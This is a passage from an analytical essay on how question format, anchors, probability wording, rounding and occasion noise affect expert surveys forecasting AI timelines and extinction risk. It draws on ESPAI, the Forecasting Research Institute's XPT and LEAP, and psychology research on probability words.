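Research on risk communication suggests that the answer format plays a role, but probably a small one. Savadori (2025) reports that people consistently see a "1 in 50" chance of disease as higher than "20 in 1000", though the two are equal, and ran ten preregistered experiments to find out why. If the same bias applies when people produce numbers, they would need a larger X in "1 in X" to convey that a risk is low, which would lower their probability estimates. But a difference in ratings on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high" does little to show that the format could change estimates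 by a factor of 600,000.

As a percentage, 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, which hardly anyone will type into a survey. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, but warns that readers sometimes take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. The examples probably influenced answers more than the format did, since several people kept copying the lowest example after the list changed, though the "1 in X" format made copying easy.

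### Would AI researchers' answers fall too?

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for XPT participants, because most of the experts had considered these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader accepted this but pointed out that the drop was six orders of magnitude. If superforecasters' estimates fell by only three, they would still be a thousand times lower.

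In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant in accuracy, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 3rd percentile. But that gap is weak evidence about who follows an anchor, and the legal professionals' experience did not protect them from anchoring on the dice. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the reference events on experts or superforecasters.

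Grace and colleagues acknowledge that ESPAI respondents may be affected to some degree, though expertise and quantitative training might limit the effect. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its 5% median at more length in the AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that a researcher whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels she has to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how she would get to 5%.

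Some people who think a risk is tiny have a tiny number in mind, but many may have no number at all. The institute's participants first gave a median estimate of 5% and later one of 1 in 15 million. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

The answer scale itself may also push small numbers up. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that the beliefs people report depend on an uninformative default that the question's design creates, even when they have an incentive to be truthful. Suppose the default is 50%, the middle of the scale, and that it gets a tenth of the weight in a researcher's answer. If she believes the risk is 0.01%, she will report

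0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

Suppose people's answers are pulled one tenth of the way from their true belief towards 50%. Someone who believes a probability is 30% would report 32%, but someone who believes it is 0.01% would report about 5%, which is 500 times too high. Not everyone can be answering this way, because then nobody would report less than 5%. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was about 15%.

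Grace's argument from the other answers is stronger. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if those were also failed attempts to write minuscule numbers, or if many true beliefs were above 10% and hardly any were around 5%. The ESPAI figures for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" allow a rough check. Of the respondents to that question, 47% gave at least 10%. Even if everyone else really meant zero, the mean would fall by at most about 5 points, from 16.2% to around 11%, though the median would drop to zero. The objection therefore affects the mean and the share of worried researchers much less than the often quoted median of 5%, unless the high answers are inflated as well.

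She also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give lower numbers, because they would already have seen such examples. Instead, the respondents who reported having thought most about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which could hide the effect. Thinking about AI risk also mostly involves reading other people's percentages rather than statistics on rare events such as lightning deaths, so these respondents may not have seen many such examples.

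Grace is right that a single extreme result from the public is not enough to overturn the survey, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable. But the result does undermine any use of the exact figure, for example in a cost-benefit calculation where 5% and 0.5% would lead to different policies.

### Can anyone estimate very small probabilities?

Doctors have trouble with rare events even in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on cancer of the oesophagus in which medical experts marked their probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The scale gave them little guidance, and when they had to put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them for looks. Asking them to picture a hundred patients did not help much, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands that they could hardly imagine that many with the right characteristics.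 Asking them to choose between lotteries took too long and often involved situations that were hard to imagine.

After XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute made small probabilities a research topic. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its probability when asked to think about it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters could estimate tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their estimates would be accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. It was also trying out comparisons, in which forecasters judge whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, a lightning strike.

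If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat both as the higher figure. One reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that the errors probably aren't symmetrical, since people who should say 0.000001% are more likely to say 0.001% than the other way round. He proposed asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrowing it down. Respondents wouldn't need to know anything about lightning, but they would still see a list of magnitudes, and some might pick the bottom one, as the institute's participants did.

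Karger tried the comparison method on his interviewer, Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her error fell from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4.

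The reference event was useful to Rodriguez because she knew something about both allergies and lightning and could compare them, though this is only one example. A respondent who hears the same figure before a question about AI extinction learns hardly anything that helps answer it. Karger acknowledged that it is difficult to move from risks with a known frequency to those without one, and suggested intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now. In an early experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, some ways of asking for low probabilities produced more accurate forecasts than others, but there were only a few hundred participants and Karger did not know whether the result would last.

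### Numbers that could act as anchors in AI surveys

The years in fixed-years questions are the most obvious possible anchors. The ESPAI team has randomised whether respondents are given years or probabilities, but that changes the whole task, not just the anchor. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by the last date offered, which would fit with reading that date as "the distant future". But the median for FAOL by its own last date was only 10%, so the dates offered don't determine the answers, though they may still shift them. To measure this, a survey team could offer half the respondents 5, 10 and 20 years and the other half 20, 40 and 80, then compare the two groups' answers for 20 years.

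Respondents' earlier answers in a survey can also be anchors, such as the date they give for a job's automation just before the FAOL question. Descriptions without numbers, such as LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, may have a similar effect.

Published forecasts may also act as anchors. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, ESPAI invitations link to earlier surveys. In 2023, one link led to the abstract of the 2016 survey, which focuses on when AI will reach various milestones. AI Impacts considers only whether these links affect who takes part. They could also affect the dates people give, at least among those who click, and many AI researchers will have seen the well-known forecasts elsewhere. The effect can't be overwhelming, since the aggregate date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. An experiment could measure it by showing the previous survey's median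 to a random half of respondents.

A visible crowd forecast is probably harder to ignore than an old abstract, because it looks like good evidence, as the AI recommendations did to the pathologists. XPT participants forecast privately before seeing their teammates' forecasts. According to Karger, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% over the tournament, as one would expect if the superforecasters' lower numbers had influenced them. But the superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, away from the experts' forecasts. Participants were also exchanging arguments and reading the news, so we can't tell from the tournament what effect the numbers alone would have had.

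Even the instructions for a percentage scale contain reference points. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents in the fixed-dates format what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and that an event rated below 50% is more likely not to happen than to happen. This is enough to choose between 30% and 60%, but it doesn't help someone who thinks an event is very unlikely choose between 5% and 0.001%.

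## Experiments on probability words and round numbers

People generally prefer words to numbers when they talk about uncertainty. An AI researcher who would tell a colleague that HLMI is "likely" within 30 years has to turn that word into a percentage to answer a survey, and another researcher with the same opinion may choose a different percentage. Psychologists have mostly studied the reverse, asking people to put a number on someone else's word, but their results give a fair idea of how loosely people connect words and numbers.

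### Measuring what "likely" means

The simplest method is to ask people for the one number that best matches a phrase. This shows how much people disagree, but not how vague the phrase is to each of them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) therefore also asked for the lowest and highest probability the phrase could stand for.

A third method produces a curve, called a membership function, that gives each probability a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the phrase. In the original version, by Wallsten and colleagues, people judge numbers one at a time. Wintle and colleagues simplified this by drawing straight lines between each person's lowest, best and highest numbers. If someone thinks "likely" means 70% but could mean anything from 50% to 90%, then 70% scores 1, 60% and 80% score 0.5, and 95% scores 0. Averaging everyone's curves gives one curve per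 phrase. The researchers set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their curves cross, because both phrases fit equally well there.

### How far readers disagree

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". According to *Words of estimative probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%, but when he informally asked members of the Board of National Estimates what number they attached to the phrase, he heard figures from 20% to 80%.

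Professional readers still disagree, though less widely. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, had three people with backgrounds in intelligence or national policy read 14 political forecasts and write down the probabilities each document implied, regardless of their own beliefs. For the 201 events all three rated, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. One document described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, and the three readers put the implied chance that it would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%.

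Readers' interpretations of probability words can differ widely from the official definitions, even when the numbers appear beside the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as below 33% and "likely" as above 66%, with "very unlikely" below 10% and "very likely" above 90%. Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports that used these terms. One group could click on a link to the definitions, while the other saw the numbers in brackets after each term. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary, the range a reader gave for a term overlapped with the official range by an average of 18.5% in the first group and 33.6% in the second. People in the first group opened the link only one time in eight.

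In a related study by the same team, readers' best numbers averaged 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", a gap of only ten points between words that the IPCC defines as at least 33 points apart. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, so they probably mixed their own views with what the IPCC authors meant. The IPCC's scale may have added to the confusion, because its ranges overlap and an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

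Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They randomly assigned 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to one of four formats. Everyone read the same eight sentences from intelligence reports, such as a statement that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the part two ranges share by the total span they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

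| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best numbers inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up definition used it. Even among people who were shown the range in brackets, 18% of the best numbers fell outside it. People also disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of the best numbers was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

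The average best number for "likely" was 73%, with a spread of 13 points, so 60% and 86% are both ordinary interpretations. Suppose two researchers agree that HLMI is "likely" within 30 years, and both think the chance that it arrives is the same every year. If one writes 60%, her median is about 23 years away. If the other writes 86%, his is about 11. One wait is about twice the other, as large a difference as between ESPAI's two question formats, although the researchers agree about AI. In a large survey, such differences in interpretation should mostly cancel out in the median, but they would make experts look more divided than they are. A question format, by contrast, shifts a whole group's answers in one direction.

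Language models interpret many of these phrases much as people do. In 2024, Belém and colleagues found that seven of the ten models they tested turned expressions of uncertainty into numbers in a human-like way, but that whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers more than people's. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal reported the same year that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human interpretations of some English phrases but not others. Newer models may do better. Because a model's own knowledge can affect its interpretation, a model used to extract probabilities from experts' written rationales might mix its own forecast into theirs.

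### Phrases that share a number but not a direction

Two phrases can express the same probability but leave different impressions. "There is a small chance that HLMI will arrive by 2030" makes people think of reasons why it might, while "it is unlikely that HLMI will arrive by 2030" makes them think of reasons why it won't. Teigen and Brun called this property directionality. Researchers can test for it by asking people to continue a sentence after the word "because" and checking whether they give reasons for or against the event.

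Whether a probability phrase is worded positively or negatively can affect decisions. In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effect was "quite uncertain". Yet a control group gave the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and that numbers did the opposite.

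Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports that the general who wrote the phrase had expected people to understand it as "not too good".

The direction of a probability phrase might also contribute to the gap between ESPAI's formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues described the three levels as a "small chance (10%)", an "even chance (50%)" and a "high chance (90%)". "Small chance" prompts respondents to think of reasons why HLMI might come early, and the fixed-years format has no such phrase. This can't be the main cause, though, because the gap is just as large in proportion at 50%, where "even chance" is neutral. The number in brackets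 should also weaken the effect. A survey team could test for the effect by replacing "small chance (10%)" with "unlikely (10%)" for a random half of respondents.

### What verbal bands cost in accuracy

If experts can't tell a 63% chance from a 70% chance, letting them answer "likely" for both in a survey loses no information. Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters can make such fine distinctions, using 764,448 forecasts by 1,718 people on 288 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters.

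The forecasters had all answered in percentages. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and checked how much worse the forecasts became. They used a two-band version to represent phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. A three-band version represented low, moderate and high confidence, and two seven-band versions represented scales of probability words. One of these was the official US scale of 2015, which has narrow bands at the ends and wider ones elsewhere.

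They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table gives the median increase in error across questions.

| Forecasters | Seven bands (2015 US scale) | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.8% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 20.1% |
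| Untrained, working alone | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.7% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 25.8% |
| Superforecasters | 1.9% | 9.9% | 51.8% | 136.1% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy because they were often both confident and right. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004. If forecasts are rounded to the midpoint of two equal bands, the 2% becomes 25% and the error rises to 0.0625, which is 156 times as large. With seven equal bands, the 2% becomes about 7% and the error is about 13 times as large. The percentage increases are large because the original errors were tiny.

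Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should use numbers, and their case is good for the intelligence agencies they had in mind. Rounding forecasts to the official seven bands made them worse on 72% of questions. This result understates the accuracy lost by using words, because the calculation assumes that every reader knows the bands and picks the midpoint, and Kent's colleagues would have done much worse than that.

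The case for precise percentages is weaker for AI timelines. The average forecast in the tournament came 72 days before the answer was known, and precision helped less on forecasts made further ahead. Rounding to three bands raised superforecasters' median error by 312% for forecasts made within about a month of the answer (leaving out the easiest ones), but by only 21% for those made more than 83 days ahead. Nobody has comparable data for forecasts made decades ahead, but precision is unlikely to help more at that range.

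Most AI researchers also have little practice at making forecasts that someone later scores. In the tournament, forecasters gained more from precision if they were more accurate, had answered more questions and revised their forecasts more often. An hour of randomly assigned training also helped. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the analysis controlled for these factors. AI researchers have plenty of both, but for this purpose they probably resemble the untrained forecasters, who lost less than 1% in accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into seven bands.

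The results for very low probabilities are relevant to forecasts of extinction. When Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast between 0% and 5% with the middle of that range, the whole group's average error fell by 2.2%. For the group as a whole, the difference between 1% and 4% carried no useful information. The same change raised superforecasters' average error by 27%, though their error on the median question hardly changed.

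### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People who answer in numbers may still use them like words. The tournament's forecasters could enter any percentage, but they favoured multiples of five, and the typical participant gave a multiple of ten about half the time. Statisticians call this clustering "heaping". A researcher who answers 10% may simply mean "small, but worth worrying about", without having rejected 8% or 13%.

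When answers heap on round numbers, a small difference between groups of respondents can move the median from one round number to the next. The 2022 ESPAI had already produced the incoherent pair of medians for extinction, 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control. Grace (2022) suggested that this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

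The 2023 answers fit her explanation, with 47% of respondents to one question and 51% to the other giving at least 10%. If hardly anyone answers 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least 10%, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. Only 661 people answered the question about loss of control, and sampling error alone could move their share by almost four points in either direction. But the means differed in the same direction in both years, so the wording may also have had a small real effect.

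Answers given in years also cluster on round numbers, as the fixed-probabilities medians of 5, 20 and 50 years suggest. If respondents near the median answer "20 years" in every edition of the survey, the median date moves one year later each year, even though nobody has changed their mind about how far away HLMI is. When people start to expect HLMI sooner, the median may stay at 20 years for a while and then drop straight to 15. The published curves should jump less, because analysts average everyone's fitted curve instead of taking the median answer.

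Surveys that let people write in any probability often get a surprising number of 50s. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that many respondents have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and use it to say that they have no idea. In a later study with colleagues, they found more 50s among people less comfortable with numbers, for events that people felt they could not control, and for questions about a single case rather than a percentage of a population.

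ESPAI's extinction questions ask for a typed probability of a single event that no respondent can control, so some respondents seem likely to write 50 to mean "I don't know". AI researchers' comfort with numbers should make this less common. On the loss-of-control question, 51.4% gave at least 10%. If just 3% of respondents wrote 50 in this sense, leaving them out would reduce that share to 49.9% and the median to about 5%. The mean would fall only from 19.4% to about 18.5%.

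The effect of writing 50% to mean "don't know" depends on the format of the timeline question. In the fixed-years format, the median probabilities were 10% for 10 years and 30% for 20 years, so answers of 50% raise the group's probabilities and make HLMI look closer. The fixed-years group still gave later dates than the fixed-probabilities group, so "don't know" answers can't explain the gap between the formats and may have hidden part of it. In the fixed-probabilities format, a respondent who doesn't know has to type a number of years and may choose a round one.

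AI Impacts could look for answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" by checking whether 50% is much more common in its published data than 40% and 60%, which are just as round. It would be better to ask everyone who answers 50% whether they think the event is as likely as not or have no idea how likely it is.

### The labelled answers in ESPAI

For some questions, ESPAI offers a choice of labels with numbers attached, and two of these questions give similar labels different ranges. One asks how likely it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In that argument, AI systems do nearly all research and speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The other asks whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

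| Label | Intelligence explosion | AI explaining its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Quite or very unlikely | 0–20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 10–40% |
| Even chance | 41–60% | 40–60% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 60–90% |
| Quite or very likely | 81–100% | above 90% |

A researcher who thinks the probability is 85% should choose the top label for the first question but only "likely" for the second. One chart in the paper by Grace and colleagues pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%. This is presumably an error in the chart, and it doesn't affect the median answer, because "even chance" is in the middle either way.

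Printing the probability range beside a label such as "likely" worked best in Budescu's and Wintle's studies. Respondents and readers can then see what the label means in each question, and respondents don't have to choose between 5% and 10%. Untrained forecasters would probably lose little accuracy by choosing among five ranges.

But the bands are too wide to pin down the average belief. When asked whether AI will explain its choices in 2028, 26% of respondents chose "very unlikely", 35% "unlikely", 20% even odds, 15% "likely" and 5% "very likely". The average would be about 25% if everyone's belief was at the bottom of their chosen band, and about 47% if everyone's was at the top.

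Bands can also hide changes in opinion. The median answer on the intelligence explosion was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the typical belief could have stayed at 50% or risen from 42% to 59%. In two related questions, respondents typed their probabilities of explosive progress within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, and the medians were 20% and 80% in all three surveys. This is some evidence that opinion was stable, although a median could easily stay at a round number like 20 or 80 even if opinion shifted.

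People who have no opinion can also choose the middle band. AI Impacts reports that 54% of respondents in 2022 thought the intelligence explosion argument had about an even chance or better of being correct. That majority includes everyone who chose "about even", whether they meant 45%, 55% or "I don't know".

Such bands would be nearly useless for questions about extinction. On the scale from the question about AI explaining its choices, 53% of the 2023 respondents asked about extinction from AI advances would have fallen in "very unlikely (below 10%)", which doesn't distinguish 9% from one in a million.

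## Asking the same experts again

The same person can give different numbers even when a survey question's wording, format and answer scale stay the same. A researcher who predicts HLMI in 2045 may say 2055 a week later, despite having learned nothing new about AI. Psychologists call this variation occasion noise. There should be little of it if experts recall a date they already hold, but more if they work one out when asked, because their answer will then depend partly on what they happen to have in mind that day.

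### Measuring reliability

The spread of answers in a survey mixes real disagreement with noise. Test-retest reliability is the share of the spread that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = V(people) / (V(people) + V(noise))

Here V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next, reliability also equals the expected correlation between people's first and second answers.

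Suppose researchers' underlying dates for HLMI have a standard deviation of 15 years, and each person's answers vary around her own date with a standard deviation of 10 years. Reliability is then 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. With the same noise, reliability would be 0.2 in a group whose underlying dates have a standard deviation of 5 years, and 0.9 in a group where it is 30 years.

AI researchers disagree widely about timelines, so their answers could have high reliability even if each person's date is quite unstable. It therefore helps to know the noise in years as well as the reliability. In all three groups, the gap between one person's two answers has a standard deviation of about 14 years (10 × √2).

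### What averaging removes

If each person's noise is independent, averaging the answers of *n* respondents reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √n. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all respondents share, such as a framing effect.

The two question formats in the 2023 ESPAI gave dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart. If researchers' actual beliefs lie halfway between, each format shifts its group's date by 8.5 years. The table combines this shift with 10 years of individual noise by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. It leaves out real disagreement between researchers.

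| Respondents | Noise left in the average | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 8.5 years | 13.1 years |
| 25 | 2 years | 8.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 8.5 years | 8.6 years |
| 1,700 | 0.2 years | 8.5 years | 8.5 years |

About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question in 2023, but for this purpose 100 would have been almost as good. Some occasion noise also affects many respondents at once, and a larger sample won't correct for that. For example, if a company releases an impressive model during a survey, many respondents may give earlier dates that week than they would a month later.

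### How noisy is expert judgment?

The dice experiment by Englich and colleagues demonstrates one source of occasion noise, although each participant answered only once. A legal professional who threw the dice before every case would give sentences that varied for reasons unrelated to the crimes. Real judges hear numbers and arguments that differ from day to day, and these could affect their sentences in the same way.

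To estimate how much noise of all kinds costs forecasters, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model of forecasting error. In their model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals that bear on it, Z\*, is positive. A forecaster picks up some of these signals, along with irrelevant ones, and forms her own reading of the sum, Z. The model then has three components:

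- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Bias makes a forecaster's estimates too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in her estimates that is correlated with the truth, and noise is the rest.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. The last column gives the Brier scores that follow from the probabilities, and lower scores are better.

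| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the tosses | always 25% | 0.19 |
| Knows the result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.20 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The forecaster who knows the first toss and the one misled by an unrelated toss both say 0% half the time and 50% the other half, so nobody could tell from their forecasts alone which of them knows something. Likewise, until the AI milestones arrive, analysts can't tell whether researchers' dates differ because some researchers are better informed or because the answers are noisy.

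Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They estimated that eliminating noise would cut forecasters' Brier scores by roughly half, about twice the gain from eliminating bias or from giving forecasters complete information. When they compared untrained individuals with superforecasters, about a quarter of the variation in the untrained individuals' readings tracked the outcomes (0.32 of information against 1.02 of noise), compared with about two thirds for superforecasters (0.60 against 0.28).

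The organisers designed the probability training to reduce bias, but among people working alone it mainly reduced noise, from 0.91 to 0.70. Bias barely changed (0.46 to 0.45), and information was 0.34 with or without training. Noise may have fallen because trained forecasters became more consistent at turning vague hunches into numbers.

"Noise" in this model includes more than occasion noise. The model gives every forecaster in a group the same bias, so if one person always expects more change than her colleagues, that tendency counts as noise too. Occasion noise therefore probably accounts for less than half of the error. The questions also stayed open for at most 180 days, and nobody knows how the error would divide for forecasts over decades.

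In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and made better use of the information spread across forecasters.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP asked its panel in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered by dividing 100% among the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are a level 7 technology ("of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. A panelist who gave 50% each to levels 8 and 9 had an expected level of 8.5.

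The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers changed much more than these averages suggest. Although 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. If each of those people (about 40 who rose and 29 who fell) moved by 1.5 levels, their changes would mostly cancel out, raising the group's mean by only 0.06.

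If the individual changes followed a bell curve, these shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. LEAP has 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts. With that many people, independent noise would typically move the experts' mean by about 0.06, less than a third of the actual rise. Something the experts had in common, such as the same news, probably caused the rise.

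Looking only at each expert's most likely level can make a change in belief seem larger than it is. The share who gave level 8 their highest probability grew from 38% to 53%, but this measure counts an expert as having switched even if she only moved from 41% on level 7 and 39% on level 8 to the reverse.

It is much harder to say why individuals moved. If learning and noise are independent, the variance of people's changes between the two waves is

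V(change) = V(learning) + 2 × V(noise)

where V(learning) is how much people differ in what they learned. Noise counts twice because it affects both answers. A standard deviation of 0.9 gives a total variance of 0.81. If everyone learned the same thing, V(learning) is zero and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.64 levels. If the noise was only 0.3 levels, differences in learning had a standard deviation of about 0.8. LEAP's two waves fit both possibilities equally well.

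The panelists had plenty to learn in the nine months between the surveys. When the second survey opened on 20 April, METR, which measures AI capabilities, put the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success at 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Some of the panelists whose forecasts fell may have learned that businesses were slow to adopt AI, so the falls were not necessarily noise, even though AI was improving so fast.

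The matched sample also includes only the 264 experts who stayed in the survey. According to Murphy and colleagues, the number of experts completing it fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. If people who answer hastily are more likely to drop out, the matched sample will look steadier than the original panel.

### Uncertainty is not noise

LEAP's finding that variation in forecasts comes about equally from uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them may sound like a measurement of occasion noise, but it isn't. Murphy and colleagues asked each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and fitted a distribution to the answers. They then combined everyone's distributions and split the variance of the result:

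total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For example, experts forecast what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. The standard deviation of their combined distribution grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 points for 2030. The share of the variance due to experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%, so disagreement between experts made up a larger share for the later date.

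An expert who gives the same wide range every time is very uncertain, but their answers contain no occasion noise. Occasion noise mostly adds to the measured disagreement between experts, because each expert answered once and some would have given a different central estimate on another day. If test-retest reliability were 0.7, about 15 of the 51 percentage points that LEAP attributes to disagreement would be noise, and the other 36 would reflect lasting differences of opinion.

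### Fresh samples and returning respondents

The ESPAI team invites a new sample of researchers for each edition, so the survey can't show whether individuals changed their minds. With hundreds of respondents, independent occasion noise could not plausibly have caused the 13-year shift towards earlier HLMI dates between 2022 and 2023. Many researchers probably revised their views after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But AI Impacts also expanded recruitment from two publication venues to six, so some of the shift may come from surveying a different mix of researchers.

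Earlier ESPAI results are harder to explain by learning alone. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier but the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Researchers who had learned that AI was progressing faster or slower than they had thought should have moved both dates in the same direction.

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 people who had answered the HLMI question in the same format both times. The matched group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. In a fresh sample of 289 researchers, the date was 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang's team calculated from the full 2016 data.

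The definition changed between the two fresh samples, so their similar forecasts don't show that opinion was stable. In 2019, new respondents estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The 2016 milestone should be harder to reach, because it covers every task and also requires machines to be cheaper. If the easier definition led respondents to give earlier dates, forecasts for the original milestone may have moved later, as they did among the returning respondents.

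The 14-year shift among the 49 returning respondents was not statistically significant, and the group is too small to average out large individual changes. If the changes in people's dates had a standard deviation of 50 years, which is possible when some answers run to centuries, chance alone would typically move the group's mean by about 7 years. A 14-year shift would then be borderline significant.

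The returning group was also not quite typical. Only 14% had earned their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. In the 2019 fresh sample, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those educated in North America. This may be why, in 2016, the returning group had already given a later date than the full sample. Surveying the same people again prevents such differences from being mistaken for a change of opinion, but it doesn't make the group representative.

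Zhang and colleagues also found that dates for narrower milestones mostly moved in the opposite direction, with 13 of 18 coming earlier in the fresh sample than in 2016. The date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller became about 25 years earlier, moving from 2059 to 2034. Researchers may have been impressed by new language models without thinking that these models brought HLMI closer. However, different people answered in each year, and each milestone had only about 37 forecasts.

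### Forecasters who publish their revisions

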